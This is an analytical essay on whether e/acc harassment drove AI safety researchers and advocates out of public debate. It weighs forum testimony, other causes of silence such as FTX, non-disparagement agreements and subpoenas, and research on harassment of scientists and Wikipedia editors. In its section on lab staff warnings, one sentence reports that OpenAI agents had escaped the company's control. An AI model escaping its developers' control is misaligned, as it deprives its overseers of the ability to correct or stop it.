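Even if X removed every post in a pile-on, the target and colleagues who watched might say less in public afterwards because they feared the consequences, which is known as a chilling effect. Some AI safety researchers do avoid X, and some play down their links to effective altruism. But most of those who have explained why give reasons other than abuse, and hardly any mention e/acc.

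### Why some researchers stay off X

In June 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a member of a forum popular with AI safety researchers suggested easy ways to improve public argument about AI. Members then discussed whether more of them should post on X.

One participant strongly advised everyone to stay off X, arguing that it draws users into a fast cycle of seeking approval and that regular readers start to think the way people tweet, in short, vague and combative fragments. The participant thought AI safety researchers had the most to lose because they need to think clearly more than almost anyone. Someone replied that many readers were already on X or had time to spare. The first participant answered that the concern was damage to people's habits of thought, not lost time.

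Another participant had blocked the site for more than half of the previous two years. On returning, the participant often found respected people arguing about uninteresting positions with opponents who had picked a side for political reasons. The participant complained about the poor discussion but did not mention insults.

Some participants mentioned hostility. One said the way to win was to stay reasonable while opponents were nasty. Another linked to a dispute among e/acc accounts, and someone doubted that it counted as an argument. But none of these people gave fear of abuse as a reason to stay away, and one did not expect X to affect them much.

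AI safety figures who say that X damages their reasoning may have understated how much strangers' insults hurt, because the hurt is harder to admit on a forum that prizes clear thinking. Still, the complaint that X encourages bad habits is plausible in itself, and people with no connection to AI make it too.

Other commenters come a little closer to blaming hostility. An effective altruist who wrote a guide to social media mutes people they dislike, blocks people who upset them, and would leave social media if it still wasn't fun after that. By contrast, when a forum member collected 20 hostile tweets in 2022, one reader said they had little interest in what people on Twitter said about "me and my allies".

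*Why is a significant amount of content by some rationality adjacent people*, a forum post, takes for granted that readers know why some people "would rather not go near" X. The poster had noticed that the writer Aella had restricted her account to approved followers, and assumed that a recent controversy was the reason. If so, she withdrew under pressure, but the poster was guessing and did not say whether the controversy involved AI.

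The clearest retreat in these discussions followed criticism from within an effective altruism forum and had nothing to do with e/acc. During the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, a participant announced a break from the thread, and possibly from the whole forum, just after another member criticised them for repeatedly making claims and then retracting them. The participant admitted to having been "a bit trigger-happy" but found the criticism somewhat hostile. People may find criticism from their own side harder to ignore than mockery from strangers.

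There has been no general exodus from X. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) reported in September that the people making AI news often debate it there before the rest of the media cover it. Leaving would therefore make it harder to influence the debate, so some people may stay despite the abuse.

### What the best-known targets did next

Helen Toner spoke to the Wall Street Journal about two weeks after losing her seat on OpenAI's board. Robison noted that she had a poor reputation online by then. She then said little until the spring of 2024. For much of that time a law firm was investigating Sam Altman's dismissal, so she had good reason to be careful regardless of what people were saying on X.

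Helen Toner's long podcast interview in May 2024 drew new attacks, including the anonymous thread that Marcus rebutted. She testified before a Senate subcommittee that September, and the following year she started a newsletter and became interim head of her research centre at Georgetown. Tasha McCauley has been much less visible, but she seldom spoke publicly about AI before Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI either, so she may simply have returned to her normal life.

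Eliezer Yudkowsky shifted towards posting on the platform where people mock him. The forum post that mentions Aella describes him as much more active there than on LessWrong, the forum he founded. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is at least as blunt as anything in his Time essay.

Dan Hendrycks continued to write about contentious subjects after the dispute over his stake in Gray Swan. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that rival states could deter each other from racing to build superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This idea was sure to provoke people who want AI built quickly.

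Scott Wiener returned to AI safety legislation within months of the SB 1047 veto. Newsom signed his new bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after that veto. SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and explain how they follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

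The new law left out the most disputed parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement, the annual outside audit and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener probably asked for less because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, rather than because of the attacks on him. He needed Newsom's signature, and he based much of the new bill on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed. In October 2025 Wiener announced that he was running for Congress, which suggests that he was not trying to avoid public hostility.

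Jacob Coxon gave several interviews after resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. Gizmodo mocked his "media tour" and expressed astonishment at the size of the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news". His interviews with Axios and NPR, the ones with known dates, took place within two days of his announcement, before much of the backlash, so they can't show how the backlash affected him. Goertzel thinks a network of effective altruists helped Coxon. If he is right, Coxon's confidence is weak evidence of how a researcher facing the same attention alone would respond.

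None of these people was silenced, but their experience is weak evidence of how pile-ons affect people who are less established. Toner had a university post, Hendrycks ran an organisation, Wiener held elected office, and Yudkowsky had been building an audience for two decades. Hostile attention can even help such people by selling books or winning votes. A doctoral student with 300 followers has none of these protections and may soon need a job from someone who saw the memes.

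People also become prominent partly because they are willing to keep talking under attack. Anyone who gave up after a first pile-on in 2022 never became a public figure and so is not among the cases, nor is a student who deleted a draft after seeing what happened to Toner. The fact that five famous people kept speaking therefore does not show whether very few unknown people fell silent or hundreds did.

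### Warnings from laboratory staff in 2026

Employees of AI companies became much more outspoken in 2026. In July, more than 1,000 of them endorsed finding ways to pace development of the most advanced AI, according to Johnston. When Coxon resigned in September, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science research, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He also said Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

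In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), Soares and the OpenAI whistleblower Daniel Kokotajlo spoke on the record about OpenAI agents that had escaped the company's control. The article also counted OpenAI's chief scientist among those who say the global race needs to slow down or stop.

It is hard to square so much public alarm with the idea that hostility has silenced AI safety as a whole. But the growth in warnings doesn't show that nobody was deterred, because far more people had something to say. Suppose that 1,000 employees want to speak in a quiet year and fear deters 20% of them, and that alarming incidents raise the number who want to speak to 3,000 while worse abuse deters 40%. The numbers who speak are then

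1,000 × (1 − 0.20) = 800 and 3,000 × (1 − 0.40) = 1,800.

The number of public warnings more than doubles, although fear silences six times as many people as before.

Joint statements are also safer than individual posts, because critics use quote posts to single out a person, and one of a thousand signatories is a poor target. An employee who signed in July might still have been unwilling to post the same opinion alone.

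Public opinion had changed as well. Fortune (2026) argued that the claim that AI could cause human extinction had for years been mostly outside "acceptable, career-safe political speech". When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, ChatGPT was five months old and people were mostly amazed by it. By September 2026, senators from both parties were discussing the danger. Some employees who spoke out then had probably kept quiet earlier because they expected voters and employers to find the subject ridiculous. E/acc accounts may have added to the ridicule, but people laughed at predictions of robot takeovers long before 2022.

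### The retreat from the effective altruist label

Hiding an affiliation is easier to observe than deciding not to write a post. Many of those who have dropped the effective altruist name now call themselves "EA-adjacent". In 2025 several effective altruists accused senior people at Anthropic of playing down their links to the movement.

In *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*, Mjreard blames the collapse of FTX in November 2022 for effective altruists' evasiveness about the label. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud embarrassed everyone who had shared that label with him. Mjreard thinks members wrongly felt they could have prevented the fraud, and wrongly assumed outsiders held them responsible. He also thinks much of the evasiveness is habit rather than deliberate strategy.

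People who replied gave other reasons for dropping the label:

- One felt betrayed by the movement's leaders, who had given what this person considered a very weak response to a complaint about a popular blogger.
- Another guessed that many effective altruists want to seem objective, because people discount the judgement of anyone who belongs to a team.
- A newcomer liked the ideas but expected the name to suggest someone who reads a lot of blog posts and works in technology or finance.
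- A supporter of PauseAI had come to see the community as hostile to campaigning and corrupted by the AI industry, though this person still explained the connection when asked.
- Some people at Anthropic, one reader suggested, simply disagree with effective altruists who think that building advanced AI is too dangerous to attempt.

The habit of not calling oneself an effective altruist is also older than FTX. One participant recalled that many people in Britain who worked in the movement's fields did not use the label before 2020, two years before e/acc existed. They thought of effective altruism as a question about how to do good, so treating it as an identity made little sense to them.

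None of the replies blamed e/acc. One person said outsiders' mockery made them more likely to admit the connection, because the mockers usually picked the wrong faults. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* in April 2025 that he still identified as an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent". He added that he was "extremely against" embezzling billions of dollars but did not see what that had to do with the philosophy.

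E/acc supporters could most plausibly have contributed to people's withdrawal from public debate by affecting their careers. In a separate discussion, an effective altruist said they had heard several reports of people losing out on AI policy jobs because of their past involvement in effective altruism. They described animosity from Andreessen Horowitz and other firms, and said they would be "much more hesitant" to apply to Y Combinator because of Garry Tan's behaviour on Twitter. Two of effective altruism's main organisations had gone through Y Combinator's programme about eight years earlier.

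This is the closest any of these people come to saying that an e/acc supporter's posts would change what they did. Tan has publicly endorsed e/acc, so it is accurate to call him a supporter. But the choice was a hypothetical one about where to apply for support. Another participant asked how the rejected applicants knew that their affiliation was the reason, which matters because employers rarely explain a rejection. The first writer mainly blamed FTX, the OpenAI board crisis and effective altruism's own conduct in AI policy.

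One person who replied to Mjreard could not tell which of several motives explained their own distance from the label. They might tell themselves it was a strategic choice that helped them persuade people about AI safety, when in fact they were unconsciously avoiding something with low status. If that is common, people affected by ridicule may sincerely give another explanation, which makes even honest testimony hard to use.

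### Other reasons for silence

People who know most about AI companies often have the strongest financial reasons to keep quiet. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, or became his to keep. He gave up a potentially large sum before any stranger had insulted him. A colleague who shared his doubts and had a mortgage to pay might have said nothing and waited for the equity to vest.

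Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened in its exit documents to take away equity they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms, Altman apologised and the company said it would release former employees from the promise. Before that, an outsider could not have known whether a former employee was silent because of the agreement or out of fear of trolls.

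Ordinary employment rules have a similar effect. Companies, think tanks and government institutes often require staff to get permission before they speak to the press or comment on policy. A researcher who posts freely as a student and stops after joining a government testing team is probably following these rules.

In 2025 OpenAI gave its critics a more direct reason to worry. While defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, it sent subpoenas for documents to several non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode was campaigning for SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home and that it demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and that the company wanted to know who was funding the group.

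A subpoena can cost a small organisation a lot in legal fees and may expose people who spoke to it in confidence. In October 2025 Zeff found that many non-profit leaders would talk only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups. This is better evidence of a chilling effect than anything in the forum discussions. But the leaders were speaking during a dispute with OpenAI and David Sacks, both of whom could do them far more harm than a joke account.

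Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the subpoenas didn't "seem great", and prefaced this with "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He meant a risk from his employer, not abuse from strangers. Calvin kept criticising the industry, as did Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, who also received a subpoena. But their work, like Toner's and Wiener's, is to speak in public.

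### How a study could separate the causes

These causes would leave different traces, so a researcher with the right records could partly tell them apart.

| Cause | Who would go quiet | When | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pile-on | The target and some who watched | Within days | AI risk, mainly on X |
| The FTX collapse | Effective altruists | From November 2022 | Their links to the movement |
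| An employer's rules | New employees | On starting the job | Policy and the employer |
| A non-disparagement agreement | Former employees | On leaving the job | The former employer |
| A subpoena | Recipients and similar groups | After it arrives | The company that sent it |
| Dislike of X | Anyone | Usually gradually | Everything, but only on X |

The study's researchers would need to define a pile-on, for example as at least 100 hostile replies and quote posts within 24 hours, before looking at what happened to the targets. They would have to include every AI safety researcher targeted by one, however obscure, and compare each with colleagues who had similar jobs, audiences and posting habits but had not been targeted.

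Measuring whether pile-ons drove AI safety figures from public debate requires comparing targets with colleagues who were not targeted, because people also left Twitter for other reasons. In a Nature survey reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists used to love Twitter* (2023), more than half of the responding scientists had cut their time on the platform in the previous six months, which the survey attributed to Musk's changes. Anyone who studied only the targets during those months would have seen many of them post less and might have blamed the pile-ons.

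Suppose that a target's posts about AI risk fall from 20 a week to 12 after a pile-on, while a matched colleague's fall from 20 to 17. The estimated effect is

(12 − 20) − (17 − 20) = −5 posts a week,

since the target would probably have posted three fewer anyway.

Even this could exaggerate the effect, because people tend to attract pile-ons in weeks when they post unusually often, and they would usually post less afterwards even without a pile-on. The colleagues should therefore include people who had just had a similarly busy week. The study would also need to record deleted posts, accounts made private, and writing published elsewhere, because a researcher who moves from X to a newsletter has not withdrawn from public debate. To measure the effect of e/acc accounts in particular, it would have to compare the pile-ons they led with other pile-ons.

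Posting records don't show what people chose not to post, so the study would also need a confidential survey. It should ask about specific events, such as a declined interview or an abandoned draft, and let people explain them in their own words before any question mentions harassment, so that the questions don't suggest the answer. The survey would also have to reach people who have left AI safety, perhaps through old staff lists and grant records, because they may be the ones hostility affected most.

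Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI safety figures. The part that relies on data from X would be difficult because X ended free access to most of its data in 2023, and deleted posts are hard to recover even for researchers who pay. The survey would be much cheaper, and a few large AI safety funders could probably reach most of the field by email. Because those funders have a stake in the results, an independent university team should write the questions and keep the replies.

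## Surveys and experiments on harassment and silence

Scientists who spoke publicly about COVID-19 or climate change are the closest comparison to AI safety figures. They also warned of a danger and often asked for costly measures against it, and far more of them have answered surveys about abuse. Journalists and volunteer Wikipedia editors are a looser comparison, but their posts and edits record what they did after an attack, so researchers don't have to rely on what they report in surveys.

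### How common attacks on scientists are

In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had discussed COVID-19 in the media or on social media. 22% of them had received threats of physical or sexual violence and 15% had received death threats, according to Times Higher Education's *Covid experts get violent threats after speaking out on pandemic* (2021). Six said someone had physically attacked them. Many of the survey invitations went through science media centres, which put journalists in touch with experts. Nature's publisher acknowledged in *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* that the respondents were self-selected rather than randomly sampled.

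The journal Science ran a larger survey in 2022. Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic* reports that Science invited 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19 and that 510 replied. Of those, 38% described at least one type of attack, and two said they had moved to a safe house.

Only about one in 19 of the researchers replied, which makes the 38% hard to interpret. The number known to have suffered an attack is

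510 × 0.38 ≈ 194 people, and 194 ÷ 9,585 ≈ 2% of those invited.

The true rate could in principle be anything from 2%, if nobody else on the list had suffered an attack, to 97%, if everybody else had. Both extremes are absurd, but less extreme assumptions also give very different answers. People with a bad experience may be keener to fill in a survey about bad experiences. If 10% of them replied, the 194 stand for

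194 ÷ 0.10 = 1,940 people,

or 20% of the list. But abuse may also make people wary of emails from strangers. If only 3% of them replied, the 194 stand for almost 6,500 people, or about two-thirds of the list. The survey's own data can't show which assumption is closer.

Recruiting on social media causes a different problem, because a survey can miss people who have already left the platform over abuse. In the summer of 2022, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed 359 physicians and scientists recruited through Twitter, according to Medical Economics' *Were you harassed online during the COVID-19 pandemic?*. Two-thirds reported harassment on social media, and 18% said someone had published their private information (Becker's Physician Leadership's *2 in 3 physicians were harassed on social media*). The share reporting harassment had risen from 23.3% in the team's 2020 survey, but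 some of that rise may reflect differences in who answered.

The campaign group Global Witness surveyed 468 climate scientists for *Global Hating* (2023), and 183 of them (39%) had experienced online abuse over their work. It collected the answers on the polling company YouGov's survey platform, which protects respondents' privacy but does not make the sample representative. The survey is more useful for comparing scientists with each other. According to figures from the report reproduced on the blog Desdemona Despair, 73% of those who appeared in the media at least monthly had experienced abuse, compared with 12% of those who had never appeared.

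The best of these surveys is probably a German one from late 2023, which *Tackling hostility towards scientists* (Sokolovska, 2025) presents with advice for universities. It covered academics in every discipline, whether or not they had ever spoken to a journalist. Of the 60,000 people contacted, 2,621 gave valid answers, a response rate of 4.4%, even lower than the Science survey's. But the questions were about communicating research in general, so people without a grievance had more reason to answer.

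In the German survey, 45% of respondents had experienced some form of hostility, a broad category in which condescending remarks and doubts about competence were among the most common complaints. Some of these came from colleagues at the respondents' own institutions. On the scale from criticism to threats, much of this would count as mockery or just criticism. Only 2–3% had received severe threats, such as of violence or death. The rate of such threats in Nature's survey was many times higher, presumably because Nature approached people who had spoken publicly about the most contentious scientific subject of the time.

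*Attacked, Harassed, Intimidated* (Mede, 2026), a review of the international research, found a similar gap. Between 30% and 45% of academics face some kind of public backlash, compared with 50–80% of scientists with media exposure. In AI safety, the higher range is more relevant to Eliezer Yudkowsky or Helen Toner, and the lower range to a researcher who publishes papers and rarely posts.

### How many say they spoke less

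The surveys asked about silence in different ways, and the wording affects the results at least as much as the choice of respondents.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, 2021 | Attacks had affected their willingness to speak to the media | About 60% |
| Australian Science Media Centre, 2021 | The same | About 40% |
| Global Witness, 2023 | Abuse had made them less likely to post about climate | 41% of those abused |
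| Global Witness, 2023 | Abuse had made them more likely to post about climate | 23% of those abused |
| German survey, 2023 | Hostility had made them doubt their own public statements | 21% |
| German survey, 2023 | Attacks may lead researchers to avoid controversial topics | 72% |

The first two figures come from Cosmos' *Trolling abuse of scientists during the pandemic*, and the Australian survey had only 50 respondents. An "affected" willingness might mean a single declined interview or complete withdrawal. In the Nature survey, the people who were abused most often were the most likely to say it had greatly affected their willingness to speak. This is consistent with abuse deterring people, though those who were already unhappy with the media may also remember more abuse. Even so, 85% of the respondents described their dealings with the media as always or mostly positive.

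The Global Witness answers are the most informative because they count people who moved in either direction. About 75 of the 183 scientists who had suffered abuse said they were less likely to post, and about 42 said they were more likely. The 75 make up 16% of everyone surveyed. The report does not measure how much anyone's posting changed, so the total amount of posting could have risen even though more people withdrew. If each of the 75 wrote one post fewer a week and each of the 42 wrote three more, the net change would be

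(42 × 3) − (75 × 1) = +51 posts a week.

The public would then hear more about climate change from fewer scientists, and the remaining ones would be those who least mind a fight.

In the German survey, far more people expected attacks to cause avoidance than admitted to any doubts about their own past statements. People may overestimate how easily others are scared off, or researchers may not like to admit, even anonymously, that strangers have shaken their confidence. The questions also differ, since someone can stand by every past statement and still pick a less contentious topic next time. It is also easy to agree that attacks "may" have an effect.

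Researchers disagree about how often scientists withdraw from public discussion. Tenove, Tworek and Mathews wrote in *Online Harassment Silencing Health Experts When We Need Them* (January 2026) that harassment was increasingly driving scientists out, when Canada had just lost its measles elimination status and needed people to talk about vaccines. ScienceUpFirst's *The dark side of public visibility* summarises a study of 732 academics who had written for The Conversation Canada, a site where scholars explain their research. More than a quarter had received toxic comments, and the study found that such comments led academics to censor themselves and put less effort into informing the public.

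But at a Berlin workshop in June 2025, Clemens Blümel, one of the German survey's researchers, said that many scientists had responded to hostility by communicating more. Ashley Anderson of Colorado State University had expected conflict to discourage scientists from correcting misinformation online and found that it did not. *When scientists are targeted, what helps?* (Henschel, 2025) reports both findings and the participants' complaint that research in this field is fragmented and anecdotal.

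Part of the disagreement may come from treating scientists as a single group. Marcinkowski, de Haas and Kohler surveyed 4,207 scientists in Germany for *Flight or flight?* and concluded that hostility during the pandemic had created insecurity that may lead some to withdraw, depending partly on how severe they judge the threat to be. If people react in opposite ways, the average effect can be near zero even when the individual effects are large.

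Abuse can also harm people without silencing them. Among climate scientists who had suffered it, 51% reported anxiety, 48% reported lost productivity and 21% reported depression, according to PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023).

### What Wikipedia editors did after a toxic comment

The largest study of behaviour after abuse comes from Wikipedia. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) covers 57 million comments left over 20 years on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors, across the six most active language editions. The researchers rated the comments with a program called Perspective and counted a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six measures, meaning roughly that eight out of ten people would object to it. Because Wikipedia keeps a public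 record of every edit, the data include comments that editors later deleted, whereas most collections of posts from X are missing deleted posts.

For each editor who received a toxic comment, the researchers counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before the comment and the 100 days after. To account for the slowdown that usually follows a busy period, they subtracted the change among editors who had been equally active on average but had received a nontoxic comment.

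On English Wikipedia, a toxic comment was associated with a loss of 1.2 active days per editor. The loss was statistically significant in all six language editions, ranging from 0.3 days in the Italian edition to 1.9 in the French. More severe comments were associated with larger losses.

Losing 1.2 active days out of 100 sounds trivial, but the average can conceal very different reactions. Every editor might have taken about one day off. Or 95% might have carried on as usual while the other 5%, who would have been active on 24 of the 100 days, left for good, since

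0.05 × 24 = 1.2.

The study's other results suggest that some of the loss came from departures. Editors of all experience levels were more likely to leave after a toxic comment than after other contributions. Newcomers were especially vulnerable, and those who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue. If 54 out of 100 newcomers would otherwise have stayed, about 30 would stay after such a comment.

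Smirnov and his co-authors claim only an association. An argument elsewhere on the site could lead to both the insult and the editor's departure. Newcomers also leave when more experienced editors reject their work, and a rejected edit may well attract a rude comment too. But editors have said in surveys that abuse made them stop, so it probably causes at least some of the departures.

Applying the result to a pile-on requires some guesswork. Most of the editors received only one toxic comment, which suggests that a pile-on of 200 in an evening would have a larger effect. But editors are volunteers who can leave without giving up an income or a cause. Perspective is designed to detect abusive language, and much of the ridicule of AI safety, such as a meme of a frightened "doomer", might score well below 0.8.

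### What happened on Twitter and Reddit

Studies of Twitter are less consistent. In *The Chilling*, Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to sort replies to journalists into those from attackers, supporters and bystanders, and found that journalists tended to post more slowly after attacks. The researchers call this a strong correlation, but it doesn't show that the attacks caused the delay, since a controversial story can both attract attackers and take longer to follow up. A delay is also a fairly mild form of silence. The researchers infer that the attackers were coordinated from patterns such as whom they replied to and on what subject, which is weaker evidence than proof of an agreement or a payment.

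Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2022) studied nearly 80,000 conversations in *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies*. People who received toxic replies were more likely than other users to stay in the conversation, respond with toxic comments and unfollow their attackers. The researchers controlled for differences in visibility and activity but could not assign the abuse at random.

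The two findings are compatible if targets argue back the same night and post less in the following days. They also show why the 41% of climate scientists who said they were less likely to post cannot simply be compared with a count of tweets. An angry reply to a heckler raises the count but doesn't inform the public about climate science. A study that measured only activity on the day of a pile-on could easily give the impression that abuse encourages speech.

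Owners of verified accounts were an exception. They were less likely than other targets to join the conversation or reply with toxic comments. At the time, Twitter mostly verified prominent people and organisations whose identity it had confirmed. These users may have been frightened, but they may also have learned that answering hecklers is a waste of time. Many of the best-known AI safety figures are in a similar position, and those who ignore insults but keep publishing have not been silenced.

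Evidence from Reddit suggests that an unfriendly reception can discourage newcomers whatever their opinions. *No Love Among Haters* (2023) compared people who had just joined hateful forums with people who had joined other forums. Among newcomers whose first contribution was a comment, getting a reply was associated with less further activity in the hateful forums than in the others, and replies in the hateful forums were generally more toxic. Among newcomers who started a thread first, the type of forum made no significant difference.

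A later study, *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), examined counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful views. It found no significant relationship between how toxic the counterspeech was and whether newcomers to hate groups stopped taking part, but more toxic counterspeech attracted more toxic replies in the same discussion. This counts against the idea that a ruder reply always silences people more effectively. It also suggests that AI safety supporters who answer mockery with insults would mostly get more insults back.

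### What experiments have tested

An experiment that exposes people to abuse at random can separate the effect of the abuse from the effects of everything that comes with it. Two experiments come fairly close to the question, but neither answers it.

*Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017) tested whether mood and earlier trolling make people behave like trolls, which bears on why ordinary users join a pile-on. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small online tasks, took an easy or a difficult quiz meant to put them in a good or a bad mood. They then joined an online discussion that was randomly assigned to begin with or without troll posts. Because the researchers told everyone to take part in the discussion, the experiment could not show whether trolling makes people keep quiet. The troll posts were also part of the existing discussion, not replies to the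 participant.

In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recruited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in six private Reddit communities, where they were free to stay silent. Participants who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were the most likely to post nothing. Among participants who did post, however, those who held this view tended to post more.

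This resembles the split among the climate scientists. A hostile atmosphere may drive some people away and provoke others, leaving the discussion to those who enjoy arguing or feel they must respond. But the researchers measured toxicity by asking participants how toxic the discussions seemed, rather than assigning it at random, and heavy posters may see more hostility because they read more of it or because they cause it. The researchers did randomise measures such as payments for taking part, which reduced the gap between silent and very active members, according to TU Dresden's *Understanding Participation Inequality in Online Political Discussions* (2025). People whose posts received more upvotes than downvotes also tended to take part more later, according to Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, though popular writers may have been keener from the start.

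Experiments that randomly assign people to receive hostile replies and then count their posts seem to be very rare. The experiments on X's feed changed what people saw, not what strangers said to them. The obvious obstacle is ethical, since no university would readily approve a study that insults people to see who stops posting.

Researchers could randomly assign protection from abuse instead. They might recruit several hundred people who post about AI risk, give half of them a filter that hides hostile replies, and count everyone's posts for six months. If the people with the filter posted more, that would be good evidence that reading abuse had discouraged the others from posting. The filter would not remove the fear of what employers and colleagues might read, so the study would measure only part of the effect of harassment on posting.

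### Whether bystanders are deterred more than targets

The best figures on witnesses to harassment come from a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedia editors, which Smirnov and colleagues cite. Of those who had witnessed harassment, 20% had stopped contributing for a while, 17% had considered giving up, and 5% had stopped altogether. Editors volunteered to take part, so people who cared about harassment were probably overrepresented, but those who had left for good were less likely to hear about the survey. Some of the witnesses may also have been targets, and the survey does not establish that witnessing harassment deters people more than being harassed does.

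Each bystander could be much harder to deter than the target and the total effect on bystanders could still be larger, because there are so many more of them. If a pile-on has a 40% chance of making its target post less and a 2% chance of doing the same to each of 500 colleagues who see it, the expected numbers are

1 × 0.40 = 0.4 targets and 500 × 0.02 = 10 bystanders.

These percentages are invented, but even at a rate of 0.1% among the 500, more bystanders than targets would be deterred. A study of AI safety that followed only the targets could therefore miss most of the effect.

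The behavioural evidence on bystanders is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that attackers tended to have a negative influence on how other users posted in the same conversation. Yet as conversations went on, replies came faster and a larger share came from bystanders, so hostility did not drive everyone away. In some cases it led to new fights, as about a third of the attackers and supporters began to attack each other. The model can classify only users who replied, so the data exclude people who left without replying.

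The silent participants in the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues were bystanders who read the discussions without posting. Their low opinion of the discussions may have come from watching hostility, but it may also have a simpler explanation, such as an existing dislike of political arguments. Some AI safety researchers have given similar reasons for avoiding X, complaining of poor arguments more than of abuse.

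Seeing a pile-on can also change what people think of the target. Sokolovska cites research in which people found scientists less credible when hate comments appeared beside their posts. If this also happens on X, a pile-on could reduce a researcher's influence even if the researcher keeps posting and no colleague is intimidated.

### How well the findings fit AI safety

AI safety figures would lose more by keeping quiet than most COVID-19 researchers would. A virologist can stop giving interviews and carry on with research. Raina MacIntyre, an Australian biosecurity professor, told Cosmos that she did not need media attention and spoke only when she had something important to add, and that abuse had affected her willingness to do so. For someone who runs a campaign group or sponsors a bill, arguing in public is central to the job, and funders and allies expect it to continue. The 60% figure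 in Nature's survey is therefore probably too high for organisers and legislators.

It may be a better guide to technical researchers, who can stop posting about extinction and continue their experiments. MacIntyre, who has been in her field for almost 30 years, thought that abuse could be more disheartening for less established researchers, and the Wikipedia results for newcomers are consistent with this. In the German survey, doctoral researchers were about as likely as professors to face hostility but more often said they had not known how to deal with it.

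Many of the COVID-19 researchers received threats of violence, whereas the documented posts by e/acc accounts are mostly mockery, with some smears. People probably withdraw less over mockery than over death threats, which is another reason not to apply the pandemic figures directly. Campaigners may face more abuse than researchers do. In a 2025 Global Witness survey of more than 200 environmental defenders, 92% reported online abuse (The Ecologist's *Environmentalists targeted on social media*), more than twice the rate among climate scientists two years earlier. If AI safety follows the same pattern, a PauseAI activist would need more protection than a researcher who writes papers on the same danger.

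Counting attacks can also hide differences between men and women. The German survey found almost identical rates of hostility, 45% for men and 45.5% for women. But among the climate scientists who had been abused, 34% of women and 3% of men said the abuse had targeted their sex or gender a fair amount or a great deal, and 13% of the women had received threats of sexual violence. Research that Smirnov and colleagues cite found women were also more likely to censor themselves to avoid harassment. A study of Toner and her fellow directors that counted only hostile replies might find equal totals and miss a large difference in their content.
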